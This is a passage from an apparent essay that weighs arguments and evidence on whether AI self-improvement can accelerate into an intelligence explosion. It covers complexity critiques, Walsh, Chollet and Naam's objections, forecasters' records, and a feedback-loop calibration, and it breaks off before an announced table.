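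Weather is chaotic, so nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Chaos is therefore a better objection to forecasting which laboratory will make the next breakthrough than to forecasting a general trend. But a trend is steady only if it averages over many separate events, and AI depends on very few companies. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so a war in Taiwan could change the overall trend.

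Even a smooth curve can be hard to forecast. In the growth equation, with the same starting values as before, the vertical asymptote comes in year 200 if r is 1.05, year 100 if it is 1.1 and year 50 if it is 1.2. The date is hard to predict because nobody knows r accurately enough, not because the equation is chaotic.

Emergence is the appearance of properties in a whole that its parts lack. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. AI researchers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, though some of the suddenness comes from how the abilities are scored. If a task counts as solved only when ten steps in a row are correct, raising the accuracy of each step from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent raises the success rate from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who studies the parts separately can miss what the whole will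 do, but the whole can still be predictable. Engineers predict the pressure of a gas, which is an emergent property, without tracking individual molecules.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its result faster than running the process step by step. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white ones. Each new row is worked out from the one before, with each cell's colour depending only on the previous colours of that cell and its two neighbours. The middle column looks random, and Wolfram conjectures that no shortcut gives the colour of its millionth cell. But the pattern grows by exactly one cell on each side at every step, so we can calculate without running it that it will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps.

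If AI research is irreducible in this sense, nobody can know what researchers will discover without doing the research. The overall rate of progress might still be as easy to predict as the width of Wolfram's pattern. Nobody has shown that irreducibility extends to the totals people are trying to forecast, which a critic would have to do.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Some critics go further and use complexity to argue that human-level AI is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the mathematician and biochemist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith say that the obstacle is mathematical. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses their argument roughly as follows:

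1. To build human-level AI, engineers must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. Therefore computers cannot have human-level intelligence.

Simon (2023), reviewing the book, lists the features that make a system complex in this sense, including a steady supply of energy that keeps it from settling into equilibrium, a boundary with its surroundings that keeps changing, and chaotic behavior. In Simon's version of the argument, AI would need an adequate model of the whole brain or of the whole environment, and both are too complex to model adequately.

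Almost everyone accepts the second premise. The third is true if a model has to be exact. But as Simon points out, we can't exactly solve even the motion of three bodies attracting one another by gravity, so a model should be judged by whether its approximation is good enough for the job. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith say that no model can fully capture natural systems such as the climate and the brain. They are probably right, but many tasks don't need a complete model. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from about forty years of records, without anyone programming the equations of the atmosphere into it. It beat the leading European system on about 90 per cent of the measures tested, up to ten days ahead, though it couldn't predict the weather a year ahead.

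Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that Landgrebe and Smith show only that such intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, while the "never" in their title requires it to be logically impossible.

The first premise is weakest for systems that learn. Training adjusted billions of numbers in language models until they predicted text well, and they became able to hold a conversation without anyone giving them an equation for it. When business customers asked for chatbots, Landgrebe used to tell them that chatbots would not work because nobody could properly model that kind of system, but ChatGPT came out a few months after the book.

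Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model. It learns from past samples, and a complex system may change until those samples no longer represent it. *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), from the university's news service, reports Smith's view that machine learning can beat people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", but that this does not show it can discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment. Mathematics, where AI has succeeded, counts as a confined setting because a computer can check every step of a proof, but conversation does not.

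The argument about the environment would also rule out human intelligence, since people have no complete model of the world either. They cope by noticing their mistakes and adjusting. A machine with human-level intelligence would have to handle a changing world about as well as people do, which is far less demanding than predicting it. Experiments can test how close AI comes to this.

### Tainter and the cost of complexity

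Complexity could also slow AI by making each further advance require too many resources. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure. All of these use resources, and societies tend to adopt the most useful ones first, so each addition brings less benefit than the last.

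Suppose a society uses C units of resources to maintain C units of complexity, which bring benefits worth 10√C units. The net benefit peaks at 25 when C is 25, then falls to 16 when C is 64 and to zero when C is 100, although total benefits have doubled since the peak. A society near that point has little left over to deal with an invasion or a run of bad harvests. Tainter's main example is Rome, which paid for its army and administration partly by debasing its silver coins, from over 90 per cent silver in the first century to under 5 per cent by the late 260s.

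Tainter later applied the idea to research. With Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, he found that American patents per inventor fell by about a fifth between 1974 and 2005, while teams of inventors grew. This agrees with Bloom and colleagues' findings on research productivity. AI may likewise need more testing, security, power stations and permits as it advances.

But AI could also reduce the resources that complexity requires, by doing much of the administration and research. Tainter accepted that new sources of energy, such as coal, had let earlier societies sustain more complexity than before. AI might do the same, or it might add another layer of complexity that takes many resources to maintain. His theory doesn't predict which will happen, or when the turning point will come.

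### When a feedback loop passes a threshold

Instead of predicting a date, one can ask what would have to be true for self-improvement to feed on itself. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences uses a measure much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which spreads if each case causes more than one new case:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

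Here a is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research, and χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and the training of the next model. Burtsev uses σ for the percentage by which productivity falls because the remaining problems are harder, not for the elasticity of substitution. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, R is 0.75 and the effect of an improvement dies away over successive rounds. If χ rises to 0.8 because the laboratory gets better at testing and using what its AI produces, even with no improvement in the AI itself, R becomes 1.2 and the effect builds up.

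Without delays, R passes 1 exactly when r in the growth equation does. A company can speed up by adding staff and chips without passing this threshold. It may also not notice when it does pass, because if R is 1.06 and each round takes six months, a small extra improvement grows by at most 12 per cent a year.

Other researchers look for the threshold inside the machine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from von Neumann's idea that a machine needs a "critical size of complication" to reproduce itself, and proposes that a machine must reach a similar threshold of introspection to improve itself. Burtsev's threshold instead applies to the whole development process, including the people in it.

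Several laboratories can also sustain accelerating progress together when none could alone, as can software and chips. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, meaning that each improvement leads to 0.7 of an equal improvement at the same laboratory, and that it also leads to 0.4 of one at the other. If both improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, which puts the pair past the threshold of 1. But a laboratory that sees its rivals gaining from its work may stop publishing, which would reduce the 0.4.

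Burtsev also assumes that σ rises as AI approaches the limit of current methods, so R eventually falls below 1 again. A new method could move the limit and start another episode. In the simulations below, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broad human-level ability. Only the value of a differs between rows.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
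|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates are only illustrative. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys, but nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so he chose most of the other values himself. Still, the simulations suggest that the threshold matters less than his emphasis on it implies. When a is 0.5, R never comes near 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would with no feedback. When a is 3, R barely passes 1 and drops back well before AGI, but the wait for AGI is almost halved.

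### How forecasters have done

Most of the AI forecasts that missed by a lot underestimated how fast AI would advance. If AI progress were simply unpredictable, forecasts should miss in both directions.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, the latter being people with unusually good records at predicting events. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, while experts had given it 24.6 per cent. Four results are not much evidence, especially since they all resulted from advances in language models. On the 38 questions settled so far, which cover other subjects too, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.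 Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

People who follow AI closely have predicted its test scores more accurately than its revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap.

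Forecasts about mathematics were soon much further off. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He found that company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on total output or employment by now.

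Even bold forecasters have repeatedly revised their dates. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75. In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August the same team reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". In November Lifland and colleagues called the latest acceleration "very unexpected" and again moved their forecasts earlier.

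A forecast date that can move by more than a year in three months is too unstable to plan around. But forecasts of slower progress have needed correcting too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from spring 2026 in which the median expert expected that, by the end of the year, AI could complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80 per cent of the time. A new model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050.

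### Why economists and technologists still disagree

Forecasters disagree even more about the economy. Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Economists are mostly at the low end, and AI researchers and company leaders at the high end.

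Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the 2022 tournament, which offered participants rewards for explaining their reasoning and predicting the other side's answers. The sides were superforecasters and experts, so they corresponded only roughly to economists and technologists. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median probability fell from 5 to 2.5 per cent, while the experts' stayed at 25. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarize the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

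Asterisk concludes that the arguments are weak, so people fall back on beliefs they formed long before they thought about AI. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces ordinary growth under some assumptions and infinite growth under others, and a reader who already favours one set has little reason to switch. Suppose a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave explosive growth a 2.5 per cent chance should raise that to 4.9 per cent, and someone who gave it 25 per cent should raise that to 40 per cent. To bring the first person up to 25 per cent, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely, rather than twice.

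A more direct comparison suggests that the dispute is mainly about the economy rather than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 per cent, and AI experts put it at 62 per cent. The median forecast for economic growth was 2.5 per cent a year in every group, including employees of AI companies. The technologists who publish forecasts of explosive growth may therefore be atypical of their field.

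Most of the disagreement among the surveyed experts came from their differing views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. This fits Coey's argument that the split is largely due to how seriously economists take weak links. The surveyed economists pointed out that electricity took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

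### Unpredictability and confident denial

Critics who say that nobody can predict the course of AI often predict it themselves, usually by saying that progress will slow down. If complex systems are too unpredictable for anyone to forecast a runaway rise, nobody can confidently forecast a levelling-off either. Someone certain that economic growth will stay between 2 and 3 per cent can dismiss explosive growth, but anyone who doubts that growth can be forecast has to give it some chance. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason for precaution.

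A critic can answer that ignorance doesn't make every outcome equally likely. A forecast that names a date and a sequence of events can fail in many ways, so one can doubt it without having a better forecast. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence rests on similar reasoning. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 in particular, but a much weaker reason to rule out a runaway process at any date, because ruling that out is a claim about every path AI might take.

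Past accuracy doesn't show who is right about the long run. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning the mathematics gold medal it won in 2025, which is some reason to doubt their similar figure for explosive growth. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their views on long-term risks.

The economists in the institute's 2026 survey were less dismissive than their central forecast suggests. They gave a 14 per cent chance to rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Their median forecast for economic growth in 2050 under this scenario was 3.5 per cent a year, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent.

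## Whether intelligence can keep increasing

Good's argument assumes that a machine can keep raising its intelligence long after it has passed ours. Some AI researchers doubt this, even though they expect machines to overtake people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave six arguments against a runaway rise in intelligence. Other critics argue that intelligence depends too heavily on its surroundings to grow by itself, or that better minds are too hard to design.

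### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh first argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a dog might learn the game given thousands of years of training, but admitted that this is speculation. The dog is the wrong example because Chalmers's speed argument starts with machines that can already do AI research, and a good researcher who thinks a thousand times faster gets much more done in a year. Extra computing power also makes it possible to train larger networks for longer, and these networks can then do new things. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that a machine might represent problems better than we do, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as the speed.

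Walsh also sees no reason to expect a tipping point at the human level, which he considers nothing special on a range of intelligence that runs from cockroach to mouse to human. Yampolskiy answers that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything a computer can, which makes the human level a real threshold. But nobody has unlimited time, so this has little bearing on the pace of progress. A better answer is that people do most AI research, so machines that reach roughly the researchers' level can start replacing them. But this will probably happen one task at a time, so Walsh is right to doubt a sharp tipping point.

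Walsh argues that doing a task well is different from getting better at learning, and he considers this among his strongest arguments. By 2016 neural networks recognized speech very well, but this had done nothing to improve the methods used to train them. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to raise their general ability to learn. Yampolskiy calls Walsh's argument probably the best of the six objections. The distinction is sound, but Walsh's observation about AI is out of date, since AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration in AI progress.

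Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a series much like Chalmers's, in which each gain is half the one before and intelligence never exceeds double its original level. That ceiling assumes a first gain of 50 per cent. With a first gain of 1,000 per cent, it would be 21 times the original level. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains need not have a ceiling, since gains of a half, a third, a quarter and so on add up without limit. Diminishing returns could therefore mean a low ceiling, a high one or none, and Walsh has no evidence about which applies to AI.

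Walsh also argues that intelligence may run into fundamental limits. These could be physical, like the speed of light, or emerge from complex systems, like Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He concedes that human intelligence may be far below the limit, but sees little reason to assume so. According to Ord, even an ideal reasoner would need to run experiments, could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, and could lose an unfair game. He adds that progress might stop well short of that level because silicon chips or neural networks reach their limits, or because the training data leave out what people never write down. One of these limits will probably end the growth eventually, but nobody knows at what level.

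Walsh argues that no amount of intelligence can solve an undecidable problem, meaning one that no program can solve in every case. Other problems are solvable but require so many steps that even exponentially faster computers would help little. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve such problems, and that they don't distinguish people from machines because people can't solve them either. The objection matters to the singularity hypothesis only if designing a better AI is itself a problem of this kind.

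### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the mind's surroundings

François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, argues in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that no intelligence is truly general. A human mind is specialized in being human, much as an octopus's is in being an octopus, and it develops only with the right body, upbringing and culture. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing. In his view, most of our intelligence lies in books, tools and other people. He therefore thinks a better brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase its output.

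Yudkowsky replied nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an organisation he co-founded. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with coin flips. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, past flips are useless and nobody can predict the next one. But suppose the coin may be biased. A rule due to Laplace then gives the chance of heads after M heads and N tails:

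(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67 per cent chance of heads. Always predicting 73 per cent works best for a coin with exactly that bias and badly for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well with that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also adapts to coins with any other bias. People are more general still, because they notice when heads and tails alternate, while Laplace's rule stays near 50 per cent. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than people. This seems to refute Chollet's use of the theorem, though it doesn't show how hard such a machine would be to build.

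Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, but they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all similar in size and speed, so the differences between people are poor evidence about a mind a hundred times larger. He adds that chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and upbringing, yet humans far surpassed them. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that in 2017 learned Go by playing itself for three days, without studying any human games, and became far stronger than any person. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could produce as much experience as it needed. Chollet's point is more persuasive for subjects such as medicine, where a system can gain experience only as fast as patients fall ill and recover.

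In an AI Podcast interview (*François Chollet*), Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly agrees. In the MIRI reply, he guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much bottlenecks limit progress, as economists do about weak links.

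Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about history. Chollet holds that science has improved itself for centuries yet still advances at a steady pace, with no more progress in physics from 1950 to 2000 than in the 50 years before. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy. This growth refutes Chollet's claim that real systems never compound, but it isn't a measure of scientific progress, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has been slow, which he blames on bureaucracy. In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks science has been accelerating, because discoveries become tools for making more of them. None of the three can prove his view of the pace of science without an agreed unit of scientific progress.

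### Naam's square law

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing minds would stop a runaway process. He started with chemistry, where exact simulations remain out of reach for molecules with more than a few electrons, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Even with the fastest approximate methods, doubling the size of a problem quadruples the computation required.

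Suppose the same is true of designing minds, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work. A human team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. That AI can do twice as much design work, but because difficulty grows with the square, its successor is only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of 41 per cent. The successor is 1.41 times as good a designer, so the next gain is √1.41, or 19 per cent, and the ones after that are 9 and 4 per cent. Multiplying all the gains together gives:

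1.41 × 1.19 × 1.09 × 1.04 × … = 2

The first AI's descendants never get past twice its intelligence, or four times the team's.

This ceiling depends on the assumption that each machine designs its successor from scratch, in the same time and with the same computing power. Real engineers start from the system they already have. In the right-hand column below, the square law still holds, but each generation adds its work to everything done before.

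| Generation | Starting from scratch | Building on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 17.8 |

Intelligence now rises by nearly two units per generation and has no ceiling. It still doesn't take off, because each gain is a smaller percentage than the last. More generally, if the total work needed grows as intelligence to the power p, the exponent r in the growth equation is 2 − p. Under the square law, p is 2, so r is zero and growth is linear. A vertical asymptote requires p to be below 1. Naam was right that a square law would prevent a runaway process, but wrong that it would allow at most a doubling.

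In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern adds that Naam's machines never acquire more computers, whereas a successful AI company can buy four times the chips if the next step takes four times the work. Gwern also quotes an earlier version of Naam's essay, in which the AI's successor is only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI, and points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

Naam's other example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. The time chips take to double has stayed roughly constant. This counts against a takeoff but not in favour of a ceiling, since a constant doubling time is exponential growth. Nobody has measured p for designing minds. Hertling's friendly rebuttal, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compared the question to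 Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

### What more computing power buys

In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used chess data to examine how ability grows with resources, in a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent of the points. The best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for three decades, while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially.

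Felten asks what would happen if designing AI were like chess, so that each doubling of a machine's intelligence added only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence at time T would grow roughly as T × log T. Between year 100 and year 200, it would rise about 2.3-fold, whereas a quantity that doubled every ten years would rise 1,024-fold.

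Thorstad relies on similar evidence from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They found that ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess, 246 more in Go, three-day weather forecasts that were more accurate by a third of a degree, and protein shape predictions that scored 6.7 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. In each case, steady progress took exponentially more computing power. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in the five fields they studied.

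Protein folding has since become a good counterexample. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 on that scale, mainly because it learned patterns from known proteins instead of simulating the physics. A trend in computing power is a good guide to progress with existing methods, but a new method can bring progress well beyond that trend.

### Approximate answers and small advantages

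AlphaFold fits Gwern's main reply to the complexity argument, that hard problems are often hard only when the answer must be perfect. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and the number of possible routes grows very quickly as cities are added. Yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Changing the problem can also make it easier, as when a warehouse robot that navigates poorly does well once someone paints lines on the floor.

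Gwern also argues that a slightly better problem solver can get much better results. The best chess program of 2016 had an expected score of 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Among animals, extra neurons presumably bring diminishing returns, since a cat has about 11 times as many as a mouse and doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Yet having over a hundred times as many neurons as a cat was enough for humans to take over the planet.

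This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that diminishing returns make AI harmless or unimportant, but a weaker one to Felten and Naam, who doubt that self-improvement will speed up. A small advantage can win the whole prize in a contest, but a researcher who is 1 per cent better than a rival doesn't usually make discoveries twice as large. Gwern shows that AI could have enormous effects even if its intelligence grows slowly, which is compatible with most of what the critics say about that growth.

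### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Walsh remarks that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Felten discusses the same problem in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), after readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in skill. Elo is the logarithm of a player's odds, the expected ratio of points won to points lost. The table applies Thompson and colleagues' figure for chess to a program playing against its original version.

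| Computing power | Elo gain | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| × 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| × 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| × 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| × 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

If computing power grows tenfold every few years, progress in the same games is linear when measured by Elo rating, exponential when measured by odds, and almost finished when measured by expected score.

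Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation uses it to divide players into evenly spaced classes. Ord considers the odds of winning more fundamental, since Elo is calculated from them. One of Felten's readers thought that neither view could be right, because all we know is which player is better. General intelligence is harder to measure than chess skill, because people don't agree on what to measure. Chollet has argued since 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Under this definition, a model that needed a whole library to learn mathematics might count as skilled but not very intelligent.

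Some conclusions hold on any reasonable scale. Suppose a measure of intelligence stands at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 after 0, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 years, and becomes infinite after exactly one year. Its logarithm is 0, 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but also becomes infinite after one year. Ord shows that switching between any two measures that grow without limit together can't create or remove a vertical asymptote, though it can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential.

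The scale matters more when someone uses test results to predict self-improvement, as Felten does. He assumes that research speeds up in proportion to something like Elo, which implies that intelligence rises 2.3-fold between year 100 and year 200. If research speeds up in proportion to the odds instead, the same chess data imply that 1 per cent more intelligence makes research 0.6 per cent faster, and intelligence rises nearly sixfold over that period. If it speeds up with the square of the odds, 1 per cent more intelligence makes research 1.2 per cent faster, and growth is hyperbolic. Chess data cannot be used to determine which assumption is correct. That requires measuring how much faster research goes when AI improves, which also avoids having to define intelligence.

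### Ceilings above the human level

Chess skill has a ceiling on any scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cites an estimate that perfect play would earn a rating of about 3600. In 2018 he predicted that progress would flatten within a few years, and he was partly right. The developers of Stockfish, the leading program, report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on its predecessor and version 19 up to 44 more. But according to a contributor to a Lichess forum, games from balanced openings no longer show the progress, so testers start from positions that favour one side.

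This ceiling is far above the best humans. The chess engine Stockfish was rated 3547 in 2021, and Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2882. With that gap, Carlsen would score about 2 per cent of the points in games against Stockfish.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten extends the argument to tasks such as recognizing faces. Suppose people make mistakes 5 per cent of the time and a machine's error rate halves every year. The machine adds nothing until it matches people's accuracy. It then exceeds their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points after one year and gains another 1.25 in the second, but its total gain can never be more than 5. This reasoning works for tasks with a perfect score, but not for research, where solving one problem usually leaves harder ones to solve. Felten acknowledges that doing one task better may also help with others.

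AI results from 2026 make it very hard to argue that intelligence has a general ceiling near the human level. AI has solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, even with access to much the same books and papers. Chollet could fairly reply that the AI learned from centuries of human mathematics and sometimes worked with mathematicians. But if a better mind could get that much more from the same books and papers, the literature was not what had been limiting progress. AI has also found thousands of security flaws that human programmers had missed.

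Answers in mathematics and security can be checked quickly and reliably. Ord points out that much recent progress comes from training on such tasks, and that performance might level off where answers cannot be scored reliably, even with unlimited computing power. A machine could then be far better than people at proving theorems but no better than a good scientist at deciding which question deserves a year's work. If improving AI depends heavily on such decisions, self-improvement could slow however good the machine became at mathematics.

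## Whether AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues used data on AI development to try to estimate how much faster AI research goes when AI gets better, which chess data cannot show. They asked what it would take for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In September 2026, they roughly estimated that the feedback loop was a little over half as strong as it would have to be. Some critics think the gap is much larger, and evidence published since then suggests it may be closing.

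### Three elasticities

Copying AI researchers leads to acceleration if s is greater than (1 − φ)/λ, where s is the elasticity of research effort with respect to the efficiency of AI software. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition and split s into two parts, which gives a product of three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort × response of capability > 1

The return to research is λ/(1 − φ), the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1 per cent. Research effort here combines the work of people, the work of the AI systems that help them, and the computing power they use to test ideas (experimental compute). The response of research effort is the percentage by which that effort grows when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. The response of capability is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when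 its algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.

An improvement passes through all three. Better algorithms produce a better model, the model adds to the research effort, and the extra effort leads to better algorithms. As with Burtsev's R, the effect of an improvement builds up over successive rounds if the product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

A one per cent gain in capability means little without a scale. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, and define capability as the exponential of the score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. A different scale would change the two responses in opposite directions and leave their product the same, so this method avoids much of the trouble Felten had with Elo ratings.

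### The calibration

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Staff and chips at the leading laboratories have also roughly tripled each year. The two growth rates are about equal, so the return to research is about 1.

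The estimate of how much capability responds to computing power comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of it. Multiplying computing power by 2.72, the base of natural logarithms, is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a better algorithm raises capability as much as the computing power it saves would, so they also use 6.5 for the response to efficiency.

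The condition is then:

1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

Each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5).

To see how much it has really risen, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Early in 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The same gain in logarithms is ln 4 ÷ 16, or 0.087, and the product of the three elasticities is:

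1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

To reach 1, the speed-up over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal without making it run away. If each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, and so on, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original. In this model, laboratories that keep adding staff and chips at a steady rate would eventually improve their algorithms 2.3 times as fast as they would with no feedback. At a product of 0.9, they would improve them ten times as fast.

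### How far the inputs could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and fairly small changes reverse the result. They list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, some covering only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and others the whole training process. The table keeps every other input the same.

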